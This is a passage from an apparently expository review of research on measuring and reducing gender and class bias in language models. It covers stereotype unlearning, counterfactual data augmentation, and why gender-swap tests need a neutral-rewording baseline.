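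Abdullah X compared two tasks using Chilean surnames associated with the upper class. Eight recent models first estimated how likely people with various surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities, then scored applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the name. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated people with elite surnames 62 percentage points more likely to have high status than people with common ones, yet its decisions were practically the same for both groups. Across the eight models, the correlation between surname associations and decisions was only 0.20. A comparison of so few models could easily miss a real connection, and the experiment concerned class, not gender.

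The two results can both be right. Many WinoBias sentences give a model little evidence besides the stereotype, whereas the applications contained detailed evidence about each candidate. Stereotypes probably matter most when other evidence is weak. A difference within WinoBias fits this explanation. When prompted, Llama 3 70B had an average bias of 17% on sentences where resolving the pronoun requires knowledge of the world, but only 3% on those where grammar is enough.

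A more direct approach is to reduce the associations and see whether decisions become fairer. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, did this with three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. They then fine-tuned it to predict employment, income or credit risk from personal records written out as text.

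Of the 27 fairness measures compared, 23 improved, but often only slightly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the two answers fell by about 90%, from 0.56 to 0.06. The difference in error rates between men and women in the income task fell by only 7%, from 0.300 to 0.280. In the credit task, which had few examples, the same difference rose from 0.130 to 0.240. Reducing associations therefore seems to make decisions fairer, but by much less than the intrinsic score suggests.

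Arzaghi and colleagues also combined this training with CDA, adding a copy of each record with the person's gender changed. When a simple classifier used Llama's representations to predict employment, the difference in error rates was 0.268 at first, 0.258 with the training alone, 0.262 with CDA alone and 0.167 with both. The other two models showed a similar pattern on this task. For income, the combination reduced Llama's difference much less, from 0.312 to 0.280.

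### Comparing a gender swap with a neutral rewording

Researchers also use gender swaps to test finished models, by changing the gender in a prompt and counting how many answers change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* why this count is misleading by itself. On 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven answers, well within what chance could produce. Most of the changes evidently came from the model's sensitivity to wording in general.

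The neutral rewording has to be about as extensive as the gender swap. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the reworded share of the text grew from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched the amount of change when they repeated an earlier study of treatment decisions. Only 5 of 120 comparisons were statistically significant, all for adding expressive language and none for changing gender. The method can still detect a strong effect. When the question was whether the patient was male, the swap changed 87% of the answers, 84 percentage points more than the rewording did.

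A model can still be biased if swapping gender changes only as many of its answers as rewording the text does, because the swap's changes may mostly go in one direction. Suppose a rewording changes 14 of 100 hiring decisions, 7 in the applicant's favour and 7 against. If changing the applicants from men to women also changes 14 decisions, but all of them against the applicant, that is discrimination even though the total is the same.

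Yang and colleagues found a bias of this kind in Qwen3-32B when it classified biographies as those of professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. If the model gave both jobs equal probability, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. The model was usually far more certain, so the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the rewording did. Counting only the changed answers would have made the bias look negligible, although it could matter in close cases.

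The lack of a significant gender effect in the medical decisions is weaker evidence. That test used only 100 patient descriptions, and rewording a description can slightly change its medical meaning, which would make the effect of the gender swap look smaller by comparison.

### What is still unknown about the largest models

None of these experiments pre-trained a large current model on swapped text. The BabyLM collection has 100 million words, while Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion words and word parts. The largest model that Parihar and colleagues trained on swapped sentences has about a billion parameters. Trhlik and colleagues recommend small models only for finding promising methods, which researchers should then confirm on larger ones. They also warn against treating models that fill in hidden words as a replacement for large text-generating models in this research.

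It is also unclear whether the benefit of swapped pre-training text would last through later training. Sivakumar and colleagues found that teaching models to follow instructions reduced their occupational biases somewhat but left the pattern largely intact, which is a reason to address bias in pre-training. But Demir and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can add new differences between answers to men and women, which swapping the pre-training text might not prevent.

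The BabyLM tests cover grammar and basic knowledge, so they would not reveal whether false statements in the swapped copies had made a model less reliable about historical figures. Pre-training a large model on swapped copies would also be expensive. If gendered sentences were as common in Llama 3's training text as in the BabyLM collection, copying them all would add about 9 trillion words and word parts. CDS would avoid this expense but would still introduce factual errors.

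Outsiders can't calculate the usual bias scores for many commercial models, because StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs require the probabilities of individual words, which the developers don't release. Researchers can still compare these models' decisions about men and women, as long as they also measure how much a neutral rewording changes those decisions.
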